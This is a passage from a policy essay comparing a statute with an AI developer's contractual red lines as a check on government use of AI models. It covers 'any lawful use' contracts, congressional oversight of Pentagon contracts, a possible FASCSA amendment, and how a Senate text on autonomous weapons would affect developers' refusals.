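A statute has an advantage over a developer's red line because it applies to every supplier. "Any lawful use" contracts exclude whatever the law forbids, so a new prohibition would take effect in all of them at once, without renegotiation, and officials could not avoid it by changing vendors. It would also cover models that the government runs from published weights, whose use no developer controls. A developer that refused a forbidden use would be acting in line with the customer's own contract clause.

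The statute would still depend on the executive to interpret and obey it. A classified programme could break the law for years before anyone able to challenge it found out, and the people under surveillance might have trouble proving they had been watched. A developer's contract has the same weakness, but Congress can do more about it than a developer can. It can question officials under oath, withhold money, and send inspectors with clearances. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts with private companies.

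Congress could also protect suppliers who set limits, for example by amending FASCSA so that a restriction the supplier disclosed before the sale does not count as manipulating the product. An agency could still decline to buy, but it could no longer treat the restriction as a security risk.

Legislation could also weaken a developer's position. If Congress enacts the Senate text, it will have considered autonomous weapons and allowed them under conditions. A developer that still refused to support them could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up, and would have to base its refusal on conscience or its own judgment of the weapons' reliability. It could still make that argument about surveillance, because the committee's text leaves most of the legal gap there open.
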